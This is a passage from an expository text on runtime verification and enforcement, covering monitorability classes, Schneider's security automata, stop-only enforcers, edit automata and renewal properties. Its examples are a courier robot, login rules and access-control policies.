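Since safety and guarantee properties are monitorable, so is every finite combination of them using "and", "or" and "not". Manna and Pnueli call these combinations obligation properties. An example is "either h never happens, or d eventually happens", which requires a courier that enters a hazard to deliver at some point. It is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. Bauer reports that Falcone and colleagues first concluded that the obligation properties were exactly the monitorable ones, and later corrected this. Amjad and colleagues show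 why the classes differ. They take any property over the steps a and b that is not an obligation property, add a third step c, and accept every trace that contains c. The result is monitorable, because a c at any point settles the verdict, but it is not an obligation property. "Never h, and always eventually d" is also monitorable, because a single h refutes it, and it is not an obligation property either.

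Amjad and colleagues also describe a weaker and a stronger notion than this one. A property is *weakly* monitorable if it has at least one good or bad prefix. It is *strongly* monitorable if every trace eventually gets a verdict, which happens exactly when the property is both a safety and a guarantee property. "Deliver within ten steps" is strongly monitorable because the monitor always has a verdict by the tenth step. This assumes that the run continues, but if a run may stop at any point, only the trivial properties are strongly monitorable.

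Havelund and Peled, in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, classify properties by whether a finite prefix always, sometimes or never reveals a violation, and ask the same about satisfaction. This separates refuting a property from confirming it, which a single yes or no would not do. The table applies both questions to the courier.

| Property | Violations a monitor can detect | Successes it can confirm | Monitorable (no ugly prefix) |
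|---|---|---|---|
| Never h | all | none | yes |
| Eventually d | none | all | yes |
| No h before the first d, and d happens (P) | some | all | yes |
| Always eventually d | none | none | no |
| Every request is eventually served | none | none | no |
| Never h, and always eventually d | some | none | yes |

These answers do not always determine whether a property has ugly prefixes. For example, "the first step is w, and d happens infinitely often" would match the last row in the two middle columns, but it is not monitorable.

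### The cost of deciding

One way to check whether a specification is monitorable is to construct its monitor and look for an inconclusive state from which no path leads to "true" or "false". However, for an LTL formula, the monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Properties that a Büchi automaton can describe are called ω-regular. How hard it is to decide whether such a property is monitorable depends on how the property is written. If it is given as a Büchi automaton, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Bauer shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the automaton is deterministic.

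The exact complexity for LTL formulas was still unknown in 2015. Bauer had argued in 2010 that this problem was PSPACE-complete too. He observed that a formula is not monitorable exactly when, after some finite prefix, satisfying it and violating it are both liveness properties. His algorithm guesses such a prefix step by step and then tests both properties for liveness, relying on a published result that the liveness test for LTL needs only polynomial space.

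That result was wrong. Diekert and colleagues prove that deciding whether an LTL formula expresses a liveness property is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. They credit Bauer with warning them in 2012 that the published proofs were unconvincing. Without the polynomial-space test, his upper bound for monitorability no longer has a proof. Deciding monitorability is still known to be at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE and solvable in exponential space.

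Deciding whether a property is monitorable might also be easier than building a good monitor for it. For example, a monitor for "the run begins with this particular sequence" needs a state for each step of the sequence. But the property's frontier is empty however long the sequence is, so the property is clearly monitorable.

Monitorability has only recently been studied for logics that refer to real time. According to *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), the first results in a timed setting appeared in 2025.

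### Provisional and numerical verdicts

Falcone and colleagues object that very different runs get the same inconclusive verdict. Their example has the form "either p always holds, or q eventually does". For the courier, this could be "either h never happens, or d eventually happens". The runs w w and w h are both inconclusive, but if the courier stopped for good after either one, w w would satisfy the requirement and w h would violate it. They therefore propose a definition of monitorability that takes into account whether the finite run so far satisfies the property.

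Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart propose a similar refinement that replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the property would hold if the run ended now. The provisional answer is always "presumably true" for a safety property and always "presumably false" for a guarantee property. The refinement therefore adds nothing for those properties, but it does distinguish the two runs above.

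A provisional verdict is much less useful for properties such as "always eventually d". Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off forever and must be on infinitely often. The verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last observation, so it changes with every flash even though the light meets the requirement. Similarly, a courier that alternates between waiting (w) and delivering (d) would be "presumably" in violation after every w. These verdicts describe the record so far, and the next step can reverse them, so they do not detect a violation.

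Another approach replaces the yes-or-no question with a numerical one. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) studies properties that assign each trace a value, such as the longest time any request waits for an answer. After each observation, a monitor can work out which values are still possible. If one request has already waited 40 clock ticks, the longest wait is at least 40, and no future event can change that. The monitor can therefore refute, in finite time, any false claim that the longest wait is at most some number v.

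For a request that is never answered, a monitor can report a lower bound on the longest wait. This bound rises as the clock ticks and eventually passes any limit we choose. However, the monitor can never establish that the wait is infinite, because the answer may still come at the next step. It can learn even less about the average waiting time. Henzinger and colleagues define this average as a limit over the whole run, so no finite record rules out any value for it.

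## Why can a monitor that may only stop the system enforce safety and nothing more?

A monitor that only watches can report a violation of P after exactly the same prefixes as a violation of cl(P). An enforcer has a harder task because it must be sound and transparent. Fred Schneider, who had defined safety and liveness with Alpern, showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that if an enforcer can only stop the system, every rule it can impose is a safety property. Later work established which safety properties such enforcers cannot impose.

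### Three conditions on an enforceable rule

Schneider uses the term execution monitoring for mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. The class excludes compilers and theorem provers, which analyse a program's text and can therefore establish properties of all its possible runs, as well as tools that rewrite a program before it starts.

Terminating a program makes its run finite, so Schneider considers both finite and infinite runs. A rule must accept or reject each finite run as it stands, without repeating the final state to make the run infinite. The way the mechanism works imposes three conditions on P, the set of acceptable runs.

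1. P judges each run separately. The enforcer observes a single run and cannot compare it with others, so the rule has to be a property.
2. If P rejects a finite run τ, it rejects every extension of τ: ∀τ: τ ∉ P ⇒ (∀σ: τσ ∉ P). Suppose that τ were unacceptable but the longer run τσ were fine. The program might stop right after τ, and the enforcer cannot foresee whether σ will follow. It therefore has to prevent τ, which prevents τσ as well.
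3. If P rejects a run, it rejects some finite prefix of that run: ∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i: σᵢ ∉ P). The enforcer has to terminate the program at some particular step, so it must reject the run after a finite time.

If a run σ is outside P, then P rejects some prefix σᵢ by the third condition, and it rejects everything that begins with σᵢ by the second. So σᵢ is a bad prefix. Every violation of P therefore has a bad prefix, which makes P a safety property.

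John Rushby had reached the same conclusion in 1989 for the security kernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Schneider notes that Rushby's argument was informal and depended on the particular operations a kernel offers.

Access control is a safety property, because every violation ends with somebody attempting a forbidden operation. Two other common aims of computer security are not. Preventing secret information from flowing to the wrong people is not a property at all, for the same reason that noninterference is not. Availability, meaning that no user is denied a resource forever, is a property but, like guaranteed service, not a safety property.

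Counting finite runs makes the definition of safety a little stricter, as Basin, Jugé and colleagues explain in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). For example, the rule that the first step must be d is a safety property over infinite traces, because no continuation can repair a wrong first step. Once finite runs count, it is no longer a safety property, because the empty run violates the rule and adding a d can still repair it. The stricter definition fits what an enforcer can do. An enforcer can stop a courier whose first step would be w, but it cannot make the courier start with d.

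### Security automata

Schneider describes enforceable rules with a machine he calls a security automaton. It has a set of states, possibly infinite, and arrows between them labelled with the steps a program may take. It rejects a run only when it meets a step for which it has no arrow. In this respect it resembles Safe(m), the safety part of Alpern and Schneider's construction.

To enforce the rule, a mechanism runs the automaton alongside the program. Each time the program is about to take a step, the mechanism looks for a matching arrow. If it finds one, it lets the step happen and moves the automaton along the arrow. Otherwise it terminates the program before the step happens.

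One of Schneider's examples is a rule for programs that arrive from elsewhere, such as Java code downloaded from a website. To prevent leaks, the program may not send a message after it has read a file. The automaton needs two states:

- In the starting state, "no file read", a FileRead leads to the state "file read", and every other step leads back to "no file read".
- In the state "file read", a Send has no arrow, and every other step leads back to "file read".

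Suppose a program attempts the steps Send, Compute, FileRead, FileRead, Send, Compute.

| Attempted step | State before | Arrow | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | no file read | back to "no file read" | the message goes out |
| Compute | no file read | back to "no file read" | the step goes ahead |
| FileRead | no file read | to "file read" | the program reads the file |
| FileRead | file read | back to "file read" | the program reads the file |
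| Send | file read | none | the enforcer terminates the program |
| Compute | (terminated) | | the program never attempts it |

The output is Send, Compute, FileRead, FileRead, which satisfies the rule. A program that sends all its messages before it opens any file runs to the end unchanged.

This rule is stricter than its purpose requires. A program that reads a public timetable and then sends an unrelated message leaks nothing, but the enforcer would still terminate it. Schneider observes that all execution monitors that claim to prevent information flow enforce a safety property that implies the absence of leaks. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule it implies, but it stops some harmless runs, and in the extreme case it allows no runs at all.

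Several security automata can also run together, terminating the program as soon as any one of them has no arrow for the program's next step. Together they enforce all of their rules. A designer can therefore split a complicated policy into small automata and place each one next to the component whose steps it needs to observe.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the automaton's labels describe the program's actions. If the program can send messages in a way the designer did not classify as a Send, the enforcer lets them out and the run still satisfies the formal rule. The program must also be unable to alter the automaton's state. Both are engineering problems that arise however simple the automaton is.

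### Payment without service

Schneider's commercial example separates the enforceable part of a promise from the rest. An online seller can perform the action pay(C), in which customer C requests a service and pays for it, and the action serve(C), in which C receives the service. Consider two possible rules:

- After pay(C), the seller does nothing other than serve(C).
- After pay(C), the seller eventually does serve(C).

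A security automaton can enforce the first rule. After pay(C), it enters a state whose only outgoing arrow has the label serve(C). If the seller instead tries to start another customer's order, no arrow matches that action, so the enforcer terminates the seller's program.

Schneider points out that this rule "only limits what the service provider can do once a customer has made payment". A seller that takes the money and then stops executing does not violate it. The second rule forbids this, but no security automaton can express that rule. The run that ends at pay(C) violates the second rule, but extending the run with serve(C) satisfies it, so the violating run has no bad prefix.

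Intervention leaves C worse off. When the enforcer terminates the seller for starting the wrong order, C has paid and will never receive the service, whereas a seller that was only distracted might have served C a minute later. The terminated run is still acceptable under the first rule.

### The proof from four premises

Schneider derives his conditions from the definition of execution monitoring. The same conclusion follows from soundness and four premises about the enforcer and the system:

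1. The enforcer's decision about an action depends only on the prefix, meaning the actions that the system has attempted up to and including this one.
2. The enforcer decides on each action at once and irrevocably. It either lets the action through or halts the system.
3. The enforcer is transparent, so it leaves every run that satisfies P unchanged.
4. The system may continue in any way. After any prefix, every continuation is possible.

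**Claim.** If an enforcer that meets these premises is sound for P, then P is a safety property.

Suppose P is not a safety property. The following steps show that the enforcer lets through a run that violates P.

1. Some run σ lies outside P and has no bad prefix. For every i, the prefix σᵢ therefore has a continuation βᵢ such that σᵢβᵢ ∈ P.
2. Let the system attempt σ, and consider the moment when it attempts the i-th action. By premise 4, a system that had attempted the same i actions could go on to produce σᵢβᵢ.
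3. Since σᵢβᵢ satisfies P, transparency requires that the enforcer leave it unchanged. The enforcer must decide at once, so in that run it lets the i-th action through as soon as the system attempts it.
4. The enforcer's decision depends only on σᵢ, which is the same in both runs. It therefore lets the i-th action through when the system is producing σ as well.
5. This holds for every i, so the enforcer lets through the whole of σ. But σ violates P, and the enforcer is not sound.

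If the run σ is finite, the system stops after its last action, by which point the enforcer has let everything through. This case motivates Schneider's second condition. If σ is infinite, letting the action through was not a mistake at any step, because the run was still repairable after each one and only the complete infinite run violates P.

The proof places no limit on the enforcer's computing power. An enforcer with unlimited memory that could analyse each prefix perfectly would make the same decisions, because the prefix does not contain the information the enforcer needs.

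### The courier under a stop-only enforcer

For the courier's rule P, "no hazard before the first delivery, and a delivery eventually", the run σ in the proof is w w w …. The enforcer has to let every w through, because the next step may always be a delivery, d. It therefore allows the whole run, which violates P because the parcel never arrives.

Suppose a designer gives up transparency and programs the enforcer to halt the robot after a thousand w's. A halted robot counts as waiting forever, which violates P. The halt therefore guarantees a violation, even if the robot would have delivered the parcel (d) on its next step.

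So on the input w w w …, the output is the same trace whether or not the enforcer halts the robot. No stop-only enforcer, transparent or not, can therefore be sound for P.

Transparency matters more for other properties. The property "h happens only finitely often" allows a courier robot to enter the water any finite number of times. It is a liveness property, since any finite record can continue with endless waiting. By the proof, no transparent stop-only enforcer is sound for it. An enforcer that halts the robot when it attempts its 101st h is sound, because no output then contains more than a hundred hazards, but it enforces the stricter safety property "at most a hundred hazards". It is not transparent, because it also halts a robot that would have entered the water 101 times and then stayed dry.

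This works because an enforcer can always satisfy "only finitely often" by halting the system, after which the event cannot happen again. Halting cannot enforce the delivery clause, because that clause requires something to happen.

### The exact class

The proof shows that an enforceable property must be a safety property. Conversely, a safety property P can be enforced by a monitor that lets an action through if the resulting sequence is not a bad prefix of P, and halts the system otherwise. A run in P has no bad prefixes, so it passes unchanged. In a run outside P, the monitor halts the system just before the first bad prefix is complete. The output is then a finite run with no bad prefix, and P contains every such run because it is a safety property.

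This enforcer needs two further things: an acceptable run to output if it has to halt the system before the first action, and a way to compute its decisions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2009), in *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies*, turned these requirements into an exact theorem. They call stop-only enforcers truncation automata. A truncation automaton can enforce a property P of finite and infinite runs if and only if

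- P is a safety property,
- the empty run satisfies P, and
- an algorithm can decide, for every finite run, whether it satisfies P.

The second requirement excludes only one of the safety properties that meet the third, the one that rejects every run. If a safety property rejects the empty run, the empty run is a bad prefix. Every run extends the empty run, so the property rejects them all. An enforcer cannot enforce that property because it has no acceptable output. Even stopping the system before its first action produces the empty run, which the property rejects.

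Requiring an algorithm excludes many more properties. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) credits Mahesh Viswanathan with pointing out that any reasonable account of execution monitoring needs such a condition. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected problems in the earlier accounts and gave a better characterisation of what execution monitors can enforce.

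For example, suppose an agent submits programs to a server, and a rule forbids it to submit any program that would delete the server's log if it ran. This is a safety property, because nothing can undo a forbidden submission. A monitor that only reports violations could simulate every submitted program and raise the alarm when one deletes the log, perhaps years after its submission. Before allowing a submission, an enforcer must determine whether the program would delete the log, and no algorithm can do that for every program. The practical solution is to enforce a different rule, by running the program on the server and blocking the deletion itself.

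### Actions that an enforcer cannot stop

The theorem assumes that the enforcer can prevent any action by halting the system. Schneider noticed that this assumption fails for time. His example is a stronger form of availability, proposed by the security researcher Virgil Gligor, in which no user may wait for a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property, since the record up to the moment the limit passes is a bad prefix. But an enforcer can't prevent the violation by terminating the system, because time keeps passing while the user waits.

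If the rule counts the system's execution steps instead of seconds, a stop-only enforcer can enforce it. Suppose the limit is three steps, and a user has already waited three when the system attempts a fourth without granting access. The enforcer terminates the system, so the count stays at three and the run satisfies the rule. The user never gets the resource, just as Schneider's paying customer never gets the service.

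The step-counting rule also shows why Schneider's enforcers terminate the program instead of only refusing the offending step. Operating systems often refuse a single operation and let the program try something else. Allowing enforcers to do this does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules. Requiring them to let the program continue would shrink it, because some rules may leave no acceptable next step. Suppose the limit is three steps, two users have each waited that long, and the system can serve only one at a time. Any next step makes at least one user wait too long, so the program must stop to satisfy the rule.

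Basin and colleagues built the difference between seconds and steps into the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent by terminating the system, and only-observable ones, which it can observe but not prevent. Clock ticks are only observable. Administrative changes, such as giving an employee a new role, are often only observable too, because they happen in another part of the organisation's systems.

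Two example rules involve a limit of three ticks. In both, the enforcer can observe but not prevent the actions "tick" and "fail", and it can prevent all others.

The first rule forbids a login until more than three ticks have passed since the last failed attempt. When the enforcer observes a failed attempt, it starts counting ticks. If the system attempts a login too early, the enforcer terminates the system before the login happens. The enforcer can't control the clock, but it doesn't need to, because only a login can break the rule.

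The second rule requires every request to be followed by a delivery before a fourth tick. Suppose the enforcer has observed a request and three ticks. The run so far satisfies the rule, and a delivery could still come in time. If the next action is a tick, the run violates the rule. The enforcer could have prevented this only by refusing the request at the outset, but transparency forbids that because the delivery might have come in time.

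### The condition for enforceability

Basin and colleagues define a version of safety that takes this into account. Let O be the set of only-observable actions and U the set of runs that can occur at all. A property P is a safety property relative to U and O if

∀σ ∈ U: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: σᵢ does not end in an action from O, and ∀τ: σᵢτ ∉ P ∩ U.

A bad prefix is one that no continuation within U can repair. Every violating run must have a bad prefix that does not end in an action the enforcer can only observe. The enforcer can then prevent the violation by terminating the system before the last action of that prefix.

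Assuming an algorithm can recognise the finite runs in U, they prove that a stop-only enforcer exists for P if and only if P is a safety property in this sense, the empty run satisfies P, and an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are prefixes of runs in U that satisfy P. If the enforcer can prevent every action and every run can occur, these conditions reduce to those of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker.

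The distinction also applies to the courier. A halted robot counts as waiting, so halting it does not prevent a w, just as it does not prevent a clock tick. The table compares two courier rules with the two timed ones.

| Rule | Example of a violation | Last action | Can halting prevent it? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No login until more than three ticks after a fail | fail, tick, login | login | yes | yes |
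| A delivery before the fourth tick after a request | request, then four ticks | tick | no | no |
| No h before the first d | w, h | h | yes | yes |
| A first d within ten steps | ten w's | w | no | no |

All four rules are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but a monitor that can only stop the robot can guarantee only two of them. Adding a deadline to the delivery clause lets a monitor detect when the clause is violated, but the power to stop the robot is not enough to make the parcel arrive on time.

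The set U also relaxes the premise that the system may continue in any way. For their timed examples, Basin and colleagues choose the infinite runs in which the clock ticks infinitely often, together with the finite prefixes of those runs. "The clock always eventually ticks" is normally a liveness property. If we consider only the infinite runs in U, it becomes a safety property, because every one of these runs satisfies it and the enforcer has no violations to prevent. The guarantee comes entirely from the assumption about the clock.

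How hard it is to decide whether a rule is enforceable depends on how the rule is written. Basin and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for rules given as finite automata or LTL formulas, and EXPSPACE-complete for a version of LTL with time limits. For pushdown automata, which are finite automata with an unlimited stack for storing past symbols, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case. Basin and colleagues also show how to construct the enforcer for enforceable rules written as finite automata or in either logic.

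### What the enforcer can remember

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, but a real enforcer has finite memory. Schneider gives an artificial example of a safety property that requires a variable's value at each step to equal the sum of all its earlier values. Enforcing it would exhaust any fixed amount of memory, since the sum can grow without limit. He considers this limit unimportant in practice because the policies of real systems seem to need little storage.

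Basin and colleagues give a more natural example, in which every action has a corresponding "undo" action. After a failure, the system must undo everything it has done, in reverse order, before it continues. If it takes the steps c₁ c₂ c₃ and then fails, the only acceptable next steps are to undo c₃, then c₂, then c₁. The enforcer has to store the whole sequence, which can be any length, so no finite automaton can describe the rule.

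Whether this rule is enforceable also depends on what the enforcer can prevent. The rule is enforceable if the enforcer can prevent every action, including a failure. But if it can only observe failures, a second failure may occur while the system is still undoing its steps after the first, which the rule forbids and the enforcer cannot prevent.

Fong studied how much an enforcer loses if it remembers less. His "shallow history automata" record which actions have occurred, but not their order. They cannot enforce a rule that allows only the sequences a b c d and b a d c, along with their prefixes, although a full security automaton can. A shallow automaton has the same record, {a, b}, after a b and after b a. It must allow c in the first case and d in the second, so it allows both actions in both cases. It then accepts a b d c, which the rule forbids.

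Many rules in use need only this shallow record. The Chinese Wall policy, for example, forbids consultants who have seen one company's files from opening a competitor's. Another rule classifies programs by what they do, so one that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. "No Send after FileRead" is another example, because the enforcer only needs to know whether a FileRead has occurred.

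Fong compares the shallow record with stack inspection, the method the Java virtual machine uses to decide what code may do. Stack inspection checks only the procedures currently running. It can enforce "no b while a is running", which a shallow history automaton cannot, because the set of past actions does not show whether a is still running. But it cannot enforce "no b after a has ever run", because a leaves the stack when it finishes. If reading a file is a procedure that finishes before the program sends its message, stack inspection cannot enforce "no Send after FileRead".

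Fong proves more generally that an enforcer that distinguishes more histories can enforce more rules. The comparison is fair only if the actions are described in the same way. If every action is numbered by its position in the run, the set of past actions also determines their order, so a shallow history automaton can enforce everything that a full security automaton can enforce on unnumbered actions.

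## What does a monitor gain by holding back, dropping and adding actions?

The proof about stop-only enforcers assumes that the enforcer decides on each action immediately and irrevocably. Many real systems can delay that decision. A database, for example, can collect a transaction's changes and make them permanent only when the transaction is complete. Ligatti and colleagues showed that an enforcer with the same freedom can enforce every property that a stop-only enforcer can, and some liveness properties too, although the value of these extra guarantees depends on which finite runs count as acceptable.

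### Inserting and suppressing

An edit automaton is an enforcer with two moves. When the system attempts an action a, the automaton can

- *insert* an action of its own choice into the output, while a stays where it is, waiting for a decision; or
- *suppress* a, so that the outside world never sees it.

The automaton's other responses combine insertion and suppression. To accept an action a, it inserts a copy of a and then suppresses the original. To halt the system, it suppresses every action from then on.

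The monitor's main strategy is to suppress an action, keep a copy, and let the system continue as if the action had happened. If the withheld actions later complete an acceptable run, the monitor inserts them in their original order. Otherwise it never releases them. This works only for actions that can be delayed, which rules out many actions in the physical world.

In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a user may repeatedly obtain credentials and then log in, but may never log in as "root", the administrator account. A run is acceptable if it consists of complete rounds, each ending in an ordinary login. The table shows a user who completes one round and then tries to become root.

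| Attempted action | Is the attempted run acceptable so far? | What the automaton does | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| get credentials | no | withholds it | nothing |
| get credentials | no | withholds it | nothing |
| log in | yes | releases all three actions | get, get, log in |
| get credentials | no | withholds it | get, get, log in |
| log in as root | no | withholds it | get, get, log in |
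| log in | no | withholds it | get, get, log in |

A stop-only enforcer cannot enforce this rule, because it would have to let the first request for credentials through immediately, and the user might then leave without logging in.

### Renewal properties

Ligatti and colleagues count both finite and infinite runs, so a property also determines which finite runs are acceptable. They call P a renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

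σ ∈ P ⇔ infinitely many prefixes of σ are in P.

An infinite run is therefore acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are acceptable. The definition allows any set of finite runs to count as acceptable, and that choice determines which infinite runs are acceptable.

**Theorem (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker).** An edit automaton can enforce P, leaving every acceptable run exactly as it was, if

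- P is a renewal property,
- the empty run satisfies P, and
- an algorithm can decide, for every finite run, whether it satisfies P.

The automaton in the proof checks after each new action whether the whole run attempted so far is in P. If it is, the automaton releases everything it has withheld, including the new action. If not, it withholds the new action too. The output is therefore always the longest prefix of the attempted run that is in P.

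1. *The attempted run is finite.* The output is its longest acceptable prefix, which exists because the empty run is acceptable. If the whole run is acceptable, the output is the whole run.
2. *The attempted run is infinite and in P.* It has infinitely many acceptable prefixes, so the automaton releases its buffer infinitely often. Every action gets out in the end, and the output equals the input.
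3. *The attempted run is infinite and outside P.* It has only finitely many acceptable prefixes. After the longest one, the automaton withholds everything forever, and the output is that finite, acceptable prefix.

Case 2 uses one direction of the definition and gives transparency. Case 3 uses the other direction and gives soundness.

The automaton has no more information about the future than a stop-only enforcer does. The earlier proof fails here because transparency no longer requires the enforcer to pass each action immediately. If an infinite run is acceptable, the automaton only has to release each action from the buffer eventually.

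### Which rules are renewal properties?

Every safety property is a renewal property. If an infinite run satisfies a safety property, so do all its prefixes, and there are infinitely many of them. If the run violates the property, it has a bad prefix. Every longer prefix is also unacceptable, so the run has only finitely many acceptable prefixes.

Some renewal properties are not safety properties. For example, one property accepts the empty run and the run a a, but not a alone. The automaton enforces it by withholding the first a until the second arrives. A more useful example is the rule that any run that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, because adding an audit makes any finite run acceptable. It is also a renewal property, because every prefix that contains an audit is acceptable, and without an audit only the empty prefix is.

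Rules about transactions follow the same pattern. If a finite run is acceptable when it consists of complete, valid transactions, then an infinite run is acceptable when it completes transactions infinitely often. The login rule is of this type. It is neither a safety property, because a run that is unacceptable in the middle of a round can still be repaired, nor a liveness property, because a root login can never be repaired. If the system has no root login, the rule is a liveness property.

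Three other rules are not renewal properties:

- **Termination.** Every finite run satisfies it, so an infinite run violates it in spite of having infinitely many acceptable prefixes. The automaton has to release each action as soon as it arrives, since the system might stop there, and so it releases the whole infinite run.
- **Non-termination.** No finite run satisfies it, so an acceptable infinite run has no acceptable prefixes. The automaton never finds a moment to release anything, and it has no acceptable output in the meantime, because the empty run is unacceptable too.
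- **Every opened resource is eventually closed.** Here a run can keep all its promises without ever being clear of debt.

Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the problem with the third rule using the infinite run o₁ o₂ c₁ o₃ c₂ o₄ c₃ …, where oᵢ opens resource i and cᵢ closes it.

| Action | o₁ | o₂ | c₁ | o₃ | c₂ | o₄ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open afterwards | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3, 4 | 4 |

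Every resource closes within three steps of opening, so the infinite run is acceptable. But at least one resource is open after every action, so the only acceptable prefix is the empty one, and the buffering automaton would withhold the run forever. The same problem arises with only two resources if the system keeps reopening them in turn. With a single resource, each transaction begins with o₁ and ends with c₁, and the automaton can enforce the rule.

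### The case with one continuation left

The renewal condition is sufficient but not quite necessary for an edit automaton to enforce a property. Suppose the only acceptable runs are the empty run and the infinite run d d d …, in which a courier delivers parcels forever. This is not a renewal property, because the infinite run has only one acceptable finite prefix, the empty run. An edit automaton can still enforce it. Once the courier attempts its first d, only one acceptable run begins that way, so the automaton can stop reading the courier's actions and keep inserting d forever.

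Ligatti and colleagues' exact theorem therefore allows an exception. An acceptable infinite run σ may have only finitely many acceptable prefixes if, after some finite prefix, σ is the only acceptable run that extends it and an algorithm can compute σ from that prefix. Apart from this exception, the theorem's three conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Ligatti and colleagues think the exception adds little to what edit automata can do.

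The exception does guarantee progress, since the output contains infinitely many deliveries whatever the courier does after the first attempt. But the automaton makes all of those deliveries itself, so it has replaced the courier.

### The courier with a buffer

The courier's rule P requires at least one delivery, with no hazard before the first one. To use the theorem, we need to say which finite runs are acceptable. We accept the empty run and any finite run that contains a d and has no h before the first d. We call this extended property P⁺.

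P⁺ is a renewal property because every prefix from the first delivery onwards is acceptable in an infinite trace that satisfies P, while only the empty prefix is acceptable in one that violates P. The table gives the automaton's output for the four traces used from the start.

| Attempted trace | Output |
|---|---|
| w w d, then w forever | the same trace |
| w w d h, then w forever | the same trace |
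| w h w d, then w forever | the empty run |
| w forever | the empty run |

Suppose the automaton can withhold the courier's steps. It holds back the two w's in the first trace until d arrives, then releases w w d together. In the last trace d never arrives, so the buffer grows without limit and the output stays empty.

The automaton is sound for P⁺ only because we declared the empty run acceptable. Otherwise, the empty output would count as waiting forever, which violates P. The parcel gets no closer to its destination than it would without an enforcer. Ligatti and colleagues make the same allowance for the audit rule, which an edit automaton can enforce only if the empty run counts as valid.

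The theorem needs this stipulation. While the courier waits, the automaton must have an acceptable output in case nothing more happens, and only the empty output is acceptable. So the enforcer guarantees that any output visible to the outside world contains a delivery, but not that a delivery occurs.

This all-or-nothing guarantee is valuable for some purposes. If a customer's bank sees either a complete transfer or nothing, no money disappears halfway. But the guarantee doesn't help a patient waiting for an antidote, because it allows the antidote never to be given.

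### Why the enforcer cannot simply deliver the parcel

An edit automaton can insert actions, so in principle it could insert d. If it does so after the courier has attempted n steps, all of them w, its output has at most n w's before the first d.

Suppose a courier waits n + 1 steps and then delivers. This run satisfies P, so strict transparency requires the automaton to output all n + 1 w's before the d. But the first n attempted steps are the same for both couriers, so the automaton inserts d in both cases and changes an acceptable run. This holds for every n, so a strictly transparent enforcer can never insert the delivery.

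The looser version of transparency, which only requires an equivalent output, changes this. Suppose two runs are equivalent if finitely many swaps of neighbouring w's and d's turn one into the other, so that w w d and d w w are equivalent. These swaps never move a hazard past a delivery, so if two runs are equivalent, P holds for both or for neither.

The automaton can now insert d at the courier's first attempted step, pass everything that follows, and suppress the courier's own first d.

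| Attempted trace | Output | Why it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| w w d, then w forever | d w w, then w forever | equivalent to the input |
| w h w d, then w forever | d w h w, then w forever | the input violated P, and the output satisfies it |
| w forever | d, then w forever | the input violated P, and the output satisfies it |

This enforces P itself for any courier that takes at least one step, without counting the empty run as acceptable. Unlike the buffering strategy, it requires that the enforcer can deliver a parcel without the courier and that nobody cares when the parcel arrives. If the recipient does care, w w d and d w w are not equivalent, and the argument against inserting d applies again.

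Ligatti and colleagues found the looser condition hard to characterise in general. Their exact theorem for it restates the automaton's behaviour as a recursive function over streams of actions, so a designer cannot easily use it to see whether a given rule qualifies. They consider the strict version a better indication of what edit automata can do.

### The safety-progress classification

The renewal properties include some liveness properties but not others, so safety and liveness do not describe the enforceable properties well. Falcone and colleagues use a finer scheme, a version of Manna and Pnueli's safety-progress classification. It starts from a set ψ of finite runs and sorts infinite runs by how many of their prefixes belong to ψ.

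| Class | An infinite run belongs if | Courier example | Can a buffering enforcer impose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all its prefixes are in ψ | never h | yes |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is in ψ | eventually d | yes, if the empty run counts |
| Response | infinitely many prefixes are in ψ | always eventually d | yes, if suitable finite runs count |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are in ψ | h only finitely often | no |

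Reactivity properties are finite combinations of response and persistence properties, and they include every property that linear temporal logic can express. Every safety, guarantee and obligation property is also a response property.

The response condition has the same form as the renewal condition, with ψ as the set of acceptable finite runs. Falcone and colleagues showed earlier that enforcers can handle response properties, and their 2011 paper reports that enforcers can handle no properties outside this class.

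No strictly transparent enforcer can guarantee "h only finitely often", whichever finite runs we accept. Suppose the courier attempts one h and then waits. Waiting forever would make the run acceptable, so the enforcer must release that h after some finite number of w's. Once it does, the courier attempts another h and waits again, and the enforcer must release that one too. If the courier keeps doing this, the enforcer releases infinitely many hazards and violates the property, even though each release was correct because the run was still repairable at the time.

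"Always eventually d" is the opposite case, since no monitor can confirm or refute it but an edit automaton can enforce it. A finite run counts as acceptable if it is empty or ends in d. An infinite run has infinitely many acceptable prefixes exactly when it contains infinitely many deliveries. The automaton holds back each stretch of waiting until the next delivery, then releases the two together.

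The two results are compatible because the enforcer never has to predict anything. If a courier delivers ten thousand parcels and then waits forever, the enforcer adds no deliveries of its own, and its output ends at the last delivery. That output satisfies the extended property because we chose to accept finite runs that end in d.

The treatment of finite runs also explains why the resource rule is not a renewal property in Ligatti and colleagues' sense but is a response property if we consider only infinite runs. To show that it is a response property, we can mark checkpoints along an infinite run. The start is a checkpoint, and each later checkpoint is the first subsequent moment by which every resource open at the previous one has closed at least once. If every resource eventually closes, the run reaches infinitely many checkpoints, because only finitely many resources are open at any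 time. Conversely, if there are infinitely many checkpoints, any resource still open at one of them closes by the next.

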